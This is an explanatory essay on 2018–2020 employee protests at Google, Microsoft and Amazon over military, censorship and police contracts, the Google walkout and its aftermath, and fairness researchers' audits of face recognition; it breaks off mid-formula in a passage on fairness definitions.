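### Microsoft's army headset

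In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, a headset that projects images over the wearer's view, for American soldiers to use in training and combat. In February 2019 employees asked Nadella and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to cancel the contract. They also wanted the company to stop developing weapons technology, publish a policy on acceptable uses, and appoint an independent ethics board. More than 50 people had signed when the letter became public.

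Smith had already said that employees who objected to military work could ask to move to another team. The signers replied that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the army contract existed, believing it would help architects and surgeons, and that they could not withdraw that work by changing teams.

Nadella responded within days that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". In 2021 the army agreed to a production deal worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. Microsoft handed the program to Anduril, a defense company, in 2025, after years of technical problems, including tests in which soldiers complained of headaches and nausea.

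### Dragonfly, the project Google dropped

Dragonfly was a Google search app for China that would hide banned websites and return no results for some queries. Google had run a censored search engine there from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew over censorship and hacking. Dragonfly had no customer or contract, though Google needed approval from Chinese officials to launch it. The Intercept (2018) reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project before reporters revealed it in early August 2018.

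The letter that circulated that month, partly led by people who had organized against Maven, called for a "Code Yellow" rather than the cancellation of Dragonfly. A Code Yellow is Google's standard engineering procedure for urgent problems, in which an executive takes responsibility for a list of goals. The signers wanted an ethics review that included rank-and-file employees, ombudspeople chosen with employees' input, a plan for telling staff what they were building, and published assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and the air gap.

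Two employees explained this approach in an email quoted in BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine*. They wrote that relying on individuals to organize against each new project "amounts to unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", and that it assumes employees know about the project. Google had published its AI Principles only two months earlier, and work on Dragonfly had continued under them. The complaint also fits the other campaigns, since each began with a leak, an outside investigation or an old blog post, and winning one did not help employees learn about the next project.

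Miles Brundage, a policy researcher OpenAI had recently hired, told BuzzFeed News that after enough such leaks workers would want to solve "the higher level problem of transparency". So at least one person at a lab with a safety mission was following the protests with some sympathy, though he was commenting on other companies.

About 1,400 employees signed the letter. Google said publicly only that it did not comment on speculation about its plans, and managers closed off access to Dragonfly's code and documents. Some staff left the project over the secrecy. A bipartisan group of six US senators condemned the plan. Human Rights Watch (2018) and other groups wrote to Pichai, citing the employees' letter as evidence that some Google staff did not find the company's ethics processes meaningful.

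On November 27 employees published a second letter under their own names. Unlike the first, it demanded that Google cancel the project, in support of an Amnesty International campaign. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* reports that the letter began with ten names. The Intercept counted 445 by the next afternoon, including two directors, 36 managers and 70 senior engineers. Google answered that its work on Chinese search was "exploratory" and not close to launch, although its search chief had privately told staff that he aimed to launch between January and April 2019.

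A less public dispute may have done more damage to Dragonfly. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) describes it, citing two anonymous sources. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, the country's main search engine. Dragonfly's engineers collected those searches, ran them through Google, and checked which results China's censors blocked, to compile a list of thousands of banned sites for the app to hide.

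Under Google's rules, its privacy staff should have reviewed any such use of people's searches, but they learned of it from the press. They confronted the executives in charge, and Google stopped the engineers from using the data. The engineers had to use searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia instead, which were too different to help them refine the product. Google then moved several groups of engineers to other work.

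In December Pichai told Congress that Google had no plans to launch the search engine "right now". Employees later noticed some 900 changes to Dragonfly's code between December and February and suspected that work was continuing, according to TechSpot (2019), but Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation". In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" the project (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). Google told BuzzFeed News that this was not a new development, so the date of the decision remains unclear.

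The privacy team succeeded through a private confrontation. It could point to an internal rule that the project had broken, so it did not have to win an argument about Chinese censorship. But its members would not have known to object without the leak, and The Intercept's sources also credited the wider backlash with forcing executives to shelve the launch.

### Why most of the contracts survived

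| Case | Staff's part in the work | Business at stake | Leaders' response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven | Built a custom product | About $10 million a year, with hopes of more | Defended it, then gave way | Not renewed |
| Microsoft, ICE | Ran a general cloud service | $19.4 million and other government cloud sales | Condemned the policy, defended the contract | Kept |
| Amazon, police | Built a general product | Sales to many agencies | Defended it firmly | Kept until the 2020 pause |
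| Amazon, Palantir | Hosted another company's software | A large cloud customer | Did not reply to the letter | Kept |
| Salesforce, CBP | Supplied general office software | Government software sales | Condemned the policy, defended the contract | Kept |
| Microsoft, army | Adapted a commercial headset | $479 million, later up to $22 billion | Defended it firmly | Kept until 2025 |
| Google, Dragonfly | Built a custom product | Access to the Chinese market | Called it exploratory | Dropped |

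Google's engineers built Maven and Dragonfly for particular purposes, so they could see what they were contributing to, and the work would slow down if they left. Someone who maintains Azure serves thousands of customers and may never learn that ICE is one of them. Sum and colleagues cite research that found such modular work distances engineers from the consequences of what they make. Managers can also describe a general service as neutral, as Zander did when he listed mail and calendars. But Microsoft also kept its contract for the army headset, which had a specific use that its engineers could see.

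The companies also differed in how much they wanted government business. Google was new to defense work, whereas Amazon and Microsoft already ran government clouds and were competing for JEDI. If they had dropped ICE or the army, every other agency might have concluded that a few hundred employees could interrupt its service. Giving in would therefore have cost these companies far more than the $19.4 million ICE was paying.

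Belfield counts the ICE and CBP campaigns among those that were not clearly successful, and argues that companies selling to consumers are more exposed to public pressure. This may help explain Google's caution, but not why Amazon, which depends on consumers at least as much, did not give in to pressure for two years.

An executive's firmness in defending a contract also seems to matter, but it is hard to treat as a separate cause, since Bezos and Nadella may have been firm because they had more to lose. It probably still had some effect of its own, because a clear refusal gave employees less reason to expect that more signatures would change the answer.

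The number of signatures by itself explains little about the campaigns' outcomes. About 1.6 percent of Google's employees signed the first Dragonfly letter and about 0.5 percent signed the second, compared with about 2 percent at Salesforce, which kept its contract. The Amazon and Microsoft letters drew smaller shares. Amazon's 450 signers were under 0.1 percent of a workforce that included its warehouse workers. None of these letters led to a reported strike or a refusal to work like the one over Google's air gap.

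*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems, found that what a company would lose by giving in can matter as much as a campaign's visibility, or more. One of its examples is Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, whose terms prevent the company from withdrawing its services. Employees protested against Nimbus without success. By contrast, Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire, and it could drop Dragonfly without breaking any contract. The study covers only disputes that became public and does not analyze the June 2018 letters, so applying its finding to them is an inference.

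Seven cases are too few to separate these causes, and the only two projects that a company dropped within a year were both at Google. Tarnoff describes Google as unusually open, with thousands of internal mailing lists and employees who expected executives to put ethics before profit. By August, its organizers had also gained experience from the Maven campaign. The same letter might have failed over a similar project at Amazon.

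### The argument about elected governments

In October 2018, a week after Google withdrew from JEDI, Bezos said that "this country is going to be in trouble" if large technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department (CNN, 2018). He added that senior leaders had to make the right decision "even when it's unpopular", according to GeekWire. Nadella appealed more directly to democracy in defending the army headset. Voters choose the government, and in his view a company should not overrule them by deciding which public institutions deserve good technology.

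A company that makes this argument can still oppose a policy by other means. In 2017, Microsoft had joined Princeton University in suing the Trump administration over its attempt to end protections for immigrants who had arrived as children. Managers could say that courts and elections had the authority to settle such questions and a petition did not.

Employees replied that an elected government can still violate human rights, so the Microsoft letter proposed judging clients by international law. They were not trying to overrule anyone, since a government that loses one supplier can hire another. The Amazon signers demanded "a choice in what we build" and some control over how customers used it, but a few hundred signers had no more mandate from their colleagues than Bezos did. The Dragonfly letter came closest to addressing this problem by proposing a standing ethics review that included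 rank-and-file employees.

The companies did not consistently follow their own principle of deferring to elected governments. Amazon withheld face recognition from the police in 2020, although the police still answered to elected governments. Google spent more than a year building a search engine to meet the demands of an unelected government.

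## The Google walkout and the company's response

Between the two Dragonfly letters, Google employees held a far larger protest, this time over how the company treated its own staff.

### The payment to Andy Rubin

On October 25, 2018, the New York Times reported that Google had given $90 million to Andy Rubin, who created its Android phone software, when he left the company. An employee he had been having an affair with had accused him of coercing her into oral sex in a hotel room in 2013. Google investigated and found her claim credible, and Larry Page, then the chief executive, asked Rubin to resign. CNN's *One year after the Google walkout, key organizers reflect on the risk* (2019) reported that Rubin's lawyer called the allegations "demonstrably false". The Times also reported that Google had kept silent about allegations against two other executives.

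*Google Paid Android Inventor Andy Rubin $90 Million to Keep Quiet* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that Google did not deny the substance of the story. Sundar Pichai, by then chief executive, and the head of human resources emailed staff that the company had fired 13 senior managers. Executives also addressed the story at a company meeting. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at Google-owned YouTube, found their response "flimsy" and told CNN that it made people ready to go further.

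### A week of organizing

The day after the story appeared, Stapleton set up an internal discussion group for colleagues who were upset. Her first idea was something like "a day without women". She shared the group with a company mailing list for expectant and new mothers, and the group grew quickly over the weekend. Seven to nine people became the core organizers and wrote the demands and the public messages, while volunteers in other offices planned their own walkouts. An online form collected hundreds of anonymous stories, some about what happened after people reported harassment.

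Meredith Whittaker, one of the core group, had already helped organize against Maven and Dragonfly. The others included Stapleton, program manager Tanuja Gupta, and Amr Gaber, who spoke at the San Francisco rally. Early in the week, more than 200 people were planning to take part, according to *Google Workers Are Planning a Walkout this Week. Here’s What They’re Protesting* (Dobush, 2018). The Conversation reported that the organizers expected about 1,500.

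Management tried to join the protest. According to Tarnoff, three senior women, including chief financial officer Ruth Porat and the head of YouTube, invited one of the organizers to a meeting before the walkout, but the organizers declined. He calls the invitation an attempt to co-opt the protest, as executives had done with the 2017 walkout over the travel ban. Pichai told staff that he supported the walkout, and Porat took part in it.

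On Thursday, November 1, workers walked out of more than 60 percent of Google's offices at 11:10 a.m. local time. About 20,000 people took part in some 50 cities. Axios (2018) reported nearly 4,000 at the headquarters in Mountain View and nearly 3,000 in New York, where the crowd overflowed the organizers' chosen park. The workers returned to their jobs within a few hours.

The turnout was roughly a tenth of everyone who worked for Google, counting contractors and temporary staff, who also took part and who outnumbered employees by the following March. It was equivalent to more than a fifth of Google's employees, who numbered about 88,000.

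### The five demands

On the morning of the protest, the seven core organizers of the Google Walkout published their demands in The Cut, an online section of New York magazine. Google replied a week later with Pichai's email *A note to our employees* and a longer plan, *Our commitments and actions* (2018).

| Demand | Google's answer on November 8, 2018 | What Google left out |
|---|---|---|
| End forced arbitration for harassment and discrimination claims, and let every worker bring a companion to meetings with human resources | Arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment or assault; companions allowed | Discrimination claims |
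| End inequity in pay and opportunity, and show employees and contractors the data by gender, race and ethnicity | A renewed company-wide diversity goal; diverse shortlists for most jobs at director level and above | The pay data |
| Publish a report on harassment claims, including who left and with what exit package | More detail on substantiated complaints and discipline in an existing report on investigations | Exit packages |
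| Create one safe, anonymous way to report misconduct, open to employees and contractors alike | A single reporting site with live support, specialist advisers and a guide to investigations | Equal terms for contractors |
| Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive and advise the board, and put an employee representative on the board | The officer would continue monthly talks with the chief executive and advice to a board committee | The new reporting line and the board seat |

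Google also announced measures that the organizers had not asked for. It made harassment training annual and lowered the performance rating of anyone who skipped it. It told senior managers to discourage heavy drinking at company events, because the accused had been drinking in about a fifth of harassment complaints.

Forced arbitration is a contract term that makes employees settle disputes with their employer privately instead of in court. Gupta thought ending it was "the gateway to everything else", since employees could hardly discuss harassment if nobody knew how many claims there were. Google replied that it had never required confidentiality in arbitration. Its first concession covered only sexual harassment and assault. Stapleton called the exclusion of other claims a "key omission" in remarks reported by Packt Hub. A woman who believed Google underpaid her because of her sex would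 still have had to go to arbitration.

Gupta and several colleagues kept campaigning on this one demand. On February 21, 2019, a week before they were due to lobby in Washington for a federal law, Google announced that it would drop forced arbitration for all employee disputes from March 21. ABA Journal's *Google ends mandatory arbitration of workplace disputes* reports that the company also stopped making employees give up the right to bring class actions, in which many people sue together. Class actions matter for pay claims, where one person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

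The February change went further than the organizers' original demand, but it did not cover everyone. Google applied it to its own contracts with contract workers but did not require the vendors that employed many of them to do the same, according to KTVU's *Google to end forced arbitration for all worker disputes* (2019). The change also excluded other Alphabet companies, such as the self-driving car firm Waymo. Facebook, Uber and Microsoft had recently ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims, so the walkout was not the only pressure on Google. But none of the three is reported to have gone as far as Google did in February, and the timing of the announcement suggests that the continued campaign mattered.

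Further changes came in September 2020, after shareholders had also brought claims over past misconduct. *Building on our workplace commitments* (Naughton, 2020) announced $310 million for diversity programs and said the other Alphabet companies were making arbitration optional for harassment, discrimination and retaliation disputes, including those brought by contractors. Google already denied severance pay to anyone it fired for misconduct, and it now also denied it to people under investigation for sexual misconduct or retaliation. The older rule would not clearly have covered someone in Rubin's position, because Google had asked him to resign. Employees had protested over exit payments in 2018, but Google adopted the stricter rule only after the shareholder claims.

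Google never gave employees the seat on the board. One employee could not have outvoted the other directors, but might have heard about projects such as Dragonfly before the press did. A year after the walkout, CNN reported that Google had not met the demands on pay equity or the diversity officer's reporting line either.

### Temporary and contract staff

The organizers drew up their demands with advice from contract workers, who earned less than employees and had fewer benefits. Contractors also ran a greater risk if they reported harassment, because an agency can easily end a contract. The organizers asked for the same reporting process for everyone and for contractors to be able to see the pay data.

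Google's plan mostly left contractors to the suppliers that employed them. The company said it investigated complaints by contractors against its employees, but expected suppliers to investigate complaints about contractors and report back. Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies* noted that Pichai had not guaranteed that the new policies would apply to contractors.

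In December 2018 the organizers published a letter in which contract workers demanded better treatment. The following spring Google shortened the contracts of 34 temporary workers who wrote material for its voice assistant. More than 900 people signed a letter of protest, and Google promised to raise minimum standards for contract staff in the United States, according to Tarnoff. In September 2019 data analysts at a Google contractor in Pittsburgh voted to join the United Steelworkers.

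### How the walkout differed from the contract protests

The walkout had a firmer legal basis than the Maven letter because it concerned working conditions. It also drew about five times as many people as the roughly 4,000 who signed the letter. But the signers had put their names to criticism of a contract that Pichai was defending, whereas he approved of the November walkout and the chief financial officer joined it. The larger turnout therefore reflects lower risk as well as wider agreement about harassment.

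Management also found it easier to make concessions than it had during the Maven campaign, which asked the company to give up revenue and disappoint the Pentagon. No executive defended harassment, and no customer would complain if Google improved its reporting site. Yet Google refused some workplace demands as firmly as other companies refused to cancel contracts. It made concessions on procedures, and eventually on employees' access to the courts, but would not disclose pay data or give staff a place on the board. Either step would have cost management some control over the company, as would letting employees veto contracts.

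The organizers linked the two kinds of protest. Whittaker told the crowd in New York that the stories of harassment belonged with "a pattern of unethical and thoughtless decision-making" at Google over the past year, according to Refinery29 (2018). She later argued, in remarks quoted by Tarnoff, that the pursuit of profit lay behind both, and that the people drones killed resembled, in race and background, the people Google paid least. In early 2019 the organizers credited collective action with checking executives "from Maven, to Dragonfly, to the Walkout", in a statement excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

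This link was partly practical, since an employee on the board could have raised military contracts as well as pay, and people who had met while planning the walkout could organize together again. But a person could march against the payment to Rubin and still support military work. Tarnoff, who is sympathetic to Whittaker's argument, says that far from everyone in the movement agreed with it.

Linking harassment to drone contracts could also weaken the organizers' legal position. Discussing later protests, the labor law scholar Catherine Fisk told KQED that Google might argue that the law does not protect employees who accuse it of immorality while on its payroll. A complaint about an unsafe workplace avoids that argument, but one that presents harassment and drone contracts as parts of the same wrong may not.

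### The retaliation claims

On April 22, 2019, Whittaker and Stapleton told colleagues in an internal letter that Google was punishing them for organizing. Ten other employees also signed it. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes both accounts.

Whittaker worked on AI ethics at both Google and AI Now. Earlier in April, Google had disbanded a new outside council on AI ethics after employees objected to one of its members. Whittaker wrote that she then learned her role would change dramatically, and that she could stay at Google only if she abandoned her AI ethics work at both organizations. She later called this a "constructive discharge", a legal term for making a job so unacceptable that the employee has little choice but to leave.

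Stapleton had worked at Google for almost twelve years. She wrote that two months after the walkout, her manager told her that she would be demoted and would lose half the people who reported to her, along with a project already approved by the company. She said that after she complained to human resources, her manager began to ignore her, colleagues took over her work, and someone at the company told her to take medical leave although she was not ill. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer, but the atmosphere remained hostile.

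Google denied both claims. "There has been no retaliation here," a spokesperson said, adding that the company regularly reorganized teams and gave people new assignments. It later told CNN that its employee relations team had investigated both cases thoroughly and found no evidence of retaliation.

Outsiders have little evidence beyond these accounts. Stapleton's demotion came soon after the walkout, and the company's decision to reverse it somewhat supports her account, though Google may simply have wanted to avoid a lawsuit. A reorganization could explain a new assignment for Whittaker at Google, but it less easily explains why she would also have to give up work at an outside institute. Google's investigation cannot settle either matter, because the company was judging its own conduct. The walkout organizers had complained about this conflict of interest, pointing out that senior management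 assessed the performance of human resources.

About 10,000 people watched the two women's meeting that Friday, either live or on video, according to the organizers' post quoted in *Google Employees Call for ‘May 1 Day of Action’* (Kowitt, 2019). On May 1 employees held a sit-in. Their demands included letting Whittaker continue her work with full funding. Packt Hub reported that they also appealed to Page, who they said controlled Alphabet's board and could make changes that nobody else could.

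Stapleton left in June and Whittaker in July. By the anniversary of the walkout, at least four of the core organizers had left. Whittaker moved to AI Now full time, while Stapleton, who was pregnant when she resigned, did not know what her next job would be. An organizer with an outside institution to go to could more easily risk a conflict with Google.

In her farewell note, *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, Whittaker wrote that her presence "at the table" had come to serve mainly to make the debate look inclusive. She had begun organizing as an experiment to see whether the labor movement's methods could address the industry's ethical problems. She called principles and internal ethics reviews "a positive step" but thought they fell well short of what was needed.

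### The firings of late 2019

On November 25, 2019, Google fired four engineers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. It told staff that the four had committed "clear and repeated violations" of data security policies by looking at documents outside the scope of their jobs, according to Fortune (2019). The four said Google had fired them for organizing against its work with Customs and Border Protection. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had found internal documents suggesting that Google intended to seek contracts with border agencies.

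Berland had signed up for alerts about changes to certain colleagues' calendars. He later testified that he was trying to find out what part IRI Consultants was playing in the company's censorship of internal criticism. Google had hired IRI, which advises employers on how to keep unions out, that year. In December Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers. She had written a pop-up notice telling colleagues who visited IRI's website or Google's community guidelines that they had the right to take part in "protected concerted activities".

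Both sides agreed on much of what the engineers had done. Whether the firings were legal depended largely on whether Google enforced its data rules evenly or used them against organizers. Duke said that he and others had protested the rule on "need to know" documents when Google introduced it, because they expected management to use it against organizers.

### The labor board case

The workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, whose general counsel investigates such charges and decides which to prosecute. A year later, in December 2020, the agency accused Google of illegally spying on workers and firing Berland and Spiers, but dismissed the claims of Duke, Rivers and Waldman. According to BloombergQuint, the workers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said the agency's legal advisers had concluded that the law did not cover protest against the border work.

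The agency changed its position after President Biden replaced the general counsel. Peter Ohr, the acting general counsel, ordered officials to add the three firings to the case unless Google settled. Biden's later general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, took an even broader view. According to Greenlaw, she argued that the law could cover protests about race or immigration because employers control whether they discriminate at work or exploit immigrants. Her argument still requires a link to the workplace, which a protest about a customer may not have.

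The trial began in August 2021, after Berland had settled privately. *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021) cites a law professor who said such settlements usually include back pay but not reinstatement. The judge ordered Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, to answer questions from the workers' lawyer. Google had published a blog post about the workers' conduct under Walker's name, but he said others had written it and he had only approved it.

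The workers also sought Google's records of its dealings with IRI. According to Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing*, a judge ordered the company to hand over 1,507 documents that it had withheld as confidential legal advice. Some concerned an anti-union campaign called Project Vivian, which ran from 2018 to 2020. Google's director of employment law said its aim was "to engage employees more positively and convince them that unions suck." A Google lawyer had proposed finding "a respected voice" to publish an article against unions in technology companies, and IRI drafted one.

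In March 2022, before the judge could rule on the firings, Google settled with six people: the other four fired engineers and two employees whom Google had allegedly questioned coercively and disciplined, according to CNN's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* (2022). None of the four got their jobs back. Neither the terms nor the documents became public. Google said it was pleased to avoid years of legal proceedings and that it had always supported employees' right to discuss working conditions.

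Google's lawyer had told the labor board that employees had no right to protest against the company's clients. The case ended in a settlement, so the board never ruled on that claim. Spiers thought the result was about as good as workers could get from the board, but added that "this is not what worker power looks like". She had spent two years trying to get her job back, and most of the people she had organized with had left by then.

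The law gives a large employer little reason to fear such a case. The board cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years. Sharon Block, a labor policy official under President Obama, told CNN that a company worried that organizing will hurt its profits may find it "cost-effective to violate the law". Even if the engineers had won every claim, Google would have had to reinstate a few people and pay them some lost wages, and the firings would already have warned other employees.

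### Limits on internal communication

The walkout had spread through Google's mailing lists in a few days. In the following year the company began to restrict the channels and habits that had made this possible.

In January 2019 Bloomberg reported that Google had asked the National Labor Relations Board to undo a rule that let employees organize through their work email. One walkout participant told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that leaders were trying to "tamp down our ability to even coordinate" while rejecting most of the demands. Google had presented its request as a way to combat harassment, but a commentator on the labor law blog OnLabor accused it of confusing harassment with organizing. The distinction mattered because some Google employees had used the same internal forums to expose colleagues to abuse in 2017.

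In August 2019 Google discouraged staff from "disrupting the workday to have a raging debate over politics". That October some employees suspected that a new calendar tool, which the company described as protection against spam, would also help managers detect organizing. Google also restricted access to documents and cut back the meetings where anyone could question executives. Pichai told one of these meetings that the company was "genuinely struggling" with employees' trust, and blamed leaks for mistrust among colleagues. Leaks were a real problem for executives, but most employees had also learned about Dragonfly through a leak.

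Google had fired an employee for breaking its confidentiality rules, which predated the walkout. The employee challenged the rules in a California lawsuit, and in 2023 Google agreed to pay $27 million to settle it. According to Semafor's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism*, most of the money was to go to the state, and about 100,000 employees were to receive between $20 and $70 each.

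### The Alphabet Workers Union

In her farewell note, Whittaker had advised colleagues to "unionize—in a way that works". In January 2021 a group of them announced the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America. It admitted contract workers as well as employees. Because it began without a majority vote of the workforce, the law did not oblige Google to bargain with it. The union could organize campaigns and file complaints, but it could not negotiate a binding contract on pay or military work.

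The union and the fired engineers sometimes disagreed. The Communications Workers had brought the labor board case on the engineers' behalf but stopped paying for their private lawyer in March 2021, saying the board's own lawyers could handle the case. The engineers said the union had also failed to support the orders that put Walker on the witness list and uncovered Project Vivian. After the engineers settled, the union said it would keep litigating to establish that the law protects employees' "political and social justice advocacy".

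Several of the Alphabet Workers Union's later cases involved more ordinary labor issues. In 2023 the union announced a settlement for Tuesday Carne, a contract worker at a Google data center in South Carolina who had lost her job after asking about holiday pay. Her termination letter called her "un-Googley", according to the union's *Google Contractor Fired for Being “UnGoogley” Awarded Settlement by NLRB* (2023). According to Fortune (2023), the union that summer accused Google and the contractor Accenture of cutting most of the jobs on a content team to prevent a union vote.

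In August 2024, after a judge ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly, Walker asked employees not to comment on the case "both internally and externally". The union filed a charge arguing that the instruction was too broad, according to The Verge (2024). Because an antitrust ruling can affect employees' jobs as well as the company's business, the union could bring the dispute under labor law.

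## The part played by fairness researchers

Meredith Whittaker, a prominent member of the AI ethics community, was a core organizer of the Google walkout. Other fairness researchers supported the 2018 campaigns from outside by signing public letters, testing the face recognition software that companies were selling to the police, and arguing that workers should have a say in what their employers built.

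### Whittaker's two roles

While she was organizing at Google, Whittaker worked in the company's Open Research group and ran AI Now with Kate Crawford, who also worked at Microsoft. The AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019) includes an excerpt from their discussion of the protests at an event in October 2019. They said that Whittaker had become increasingly alarmed by the industry's direction, and that she and her colleagues had learned from teachers' unions, which used their collective power to "bargain for the common good".

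A union that bargains in this way makes demands on behalf of outsiders as well as its members. Striking teachers, for example, may ask for smaller classes and school nurses along with higher pay. This model helps explain why the Google organizers addressed drone contracts, censorship and harassment in a single movement, although the law treats them very differently.

Whittaker and Crawford also described AI Now's research as a guide for the organizing. The institute gave the organizers a platform at its 2018 symposium on AI ethics, organizing and accountability, for which more than 1,000 people registered. That December, a month after the walkout, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) called the protests "a hopeful model for labor organizing in the public interest".

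The fairness researchers who wrote about the movement knew it well but were not neutral observers. For instance, they wrote that Google employees had "successfully petitioned" the company to leave Project Maven, which leaves out the resignations and the leaked emails.

Whittaker is the only well-known fairness researcher among the walkout organizers whom reporters named. Her role shows that someone from the AI ethics community could lead such a protest, but it is weak evidence of how many others wanted to.

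### The academics' letter on Maven

In mid-May 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, published an open letter supporting the Google employees. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified before the United Nations about autonomous weapons, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, helped write the letter, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. More than 90 academics had signed it when it came out. By June 25 it had 1,179 signatures, according to ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*.

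The letter asked Google and its parent company to:

1. end the Maven contract;
2. promise not to develop military technologies or let the military use the personal data Google had collected;
3. refuse any part in autonomous weapons, and support efforts to ban them.

The academics worried that more accurate image recognition would not correct two existing military practices. American forces sometimes chose targets by patterns of behavior seen from the air, not by what the targets were known to have done, and analysts had been criticized for counting all adult men as militants. The academics also expected commanders to reduce human review as they came to trust the software. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. Finally, they feared that the military might combine its surveillance with Google's records of people's daily lives,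 though they cited no plan to do so.

The letter therefore combined concerns about bias with concerns about machines that kill without human control. The Future of Life Institute, which is on the safety side, covered it sympathetically. Its article *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military* discusses the letter alongside the recent boycott of the South Korean university and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. One early signer was Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who later became a leading advocate of AI safety.

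The signers also came mainly from outside fairness research. About thirty of the first hundred listed were anthropologists, media scholars or people who study science and technology as social activities. Others were computer scientists with no particular connection to the fairness field, and one was an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Crawford signed, as did Hal Daumé III, a computer scientist who has worked on fairness. The letter spread at least partly through personal contacts. Antonio Casilli, a professor in Paris, recalls in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (Casilli, 2018) that Irani invited him to sign.

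Most of these academics could criticize Google under their own names at little risk, which its employees could not easily do. Some also knew far more than a typical engineer about the law on targeted killing. They taught the students Google hoped to hire, but they did not threaten to steer those students to other employers.

About two and a half weeks after the letter appeared, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. No one can separate the letter's effect from that of the resignations, which became news in the same week. Google's AI Principles partly met the third demand by ruling out weapons, but the company did not promise to support a ban.

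### The face recognition audits

The best-known evidence from fairness research concerned a different campaign, against selling face recognition to the police. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*. They audited software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female.

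Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, so a product could do well on them and still fail on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labeled each face by gender and by skin type, using a scale that dermatologists developed, and compared the error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

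Average accuracy had hidden large differences between groups. Microsoft's product was right about 94 percent of the time overall, but it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. No company's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 0.8 percent.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in January 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

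| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the first audit had all improved, while Amazon's results were similar to its competitors' before the publicity. This suggests that naming companies pushed them to fix the problem, although some of the improvement might have come anyway as the technology advanced.

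Amazon objected that the auditors had tested an older version of its software, and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. The second point is correct, so we can't infer the error rate for matching faces from a high error rate for guessing gender. But the high error rate is a reason to test face matching before the police rely on the product.

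In the spring of 2019 more than two dozen AI researchers answered Amazon in an open letter. The signers included Bengio and employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. They defended the audit's method, argued that its results were relevant to other kinds of face analysis, and pointed out that no law governed how the police used the software. They asked Amazon to stop selling it to the police until there were safeguards.

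The Amazon employees' letter of June 2018 predated the audit and relied on the ACLU's disclosure of the police sales. A month after the letter, the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software and got 28 false matches with police mugshots. The audit later added comparisons between companies and between groups of people. Opponents of police sales could then cite the employees' objections, the ACLU's test and a published study.

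All of this was available in June 2020, when protests over the killing of George Floyd made police technology a national issue. Within a few days, IBM said it was leaving the general face recognition business, Amazon announced its one-year pause, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until a federal law regulated it. The protests probably explain the timing, and the audits help explain why the companies singled out face recognition among the many things they sold to the police.

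### Why AI Now turned to workers

A company that reduces its face recognition error rates addresses the auditors' criticism, but it can then offer the police a more accurate product. Crawford and Whittaker said in their 2019 talk that even perfectly accurate face recognition would harm some groups more than others, because the police already watch and arrest those groups more.

In their 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues described several mathematical definitions of fairness. One, calibration, requires a given risk score to correspond to the same likelihood of the predicted event in every group. Another, classification parity, requires equal error rates across groups. When the event is more common in some groups than in others, software generally cannot satisfy both.

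Suppose a court uses software to label defendants as high-risk. If released, 50 of the 100 people in one group and 20 of the 100 in another would commit another crime. In each group, the software labels 80 percent of these people high-risk, and 80 percent of everyone it labels high-risk would reoffend.

In the first group it labels 50 people, 40 of them correctly. The other 10 are among the 50 people in that group who would not have reoffended, an error rate of 20 percent. In the second group it labels 20 people, 16 of them correctly. The other 4 are among the 80 who would not have reoffended, an error rate of 5 percent. A person who would not have reoffended is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly labeled in the first group as in the second, although the label is correct 80 percent of the time in both.

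The general relation is:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

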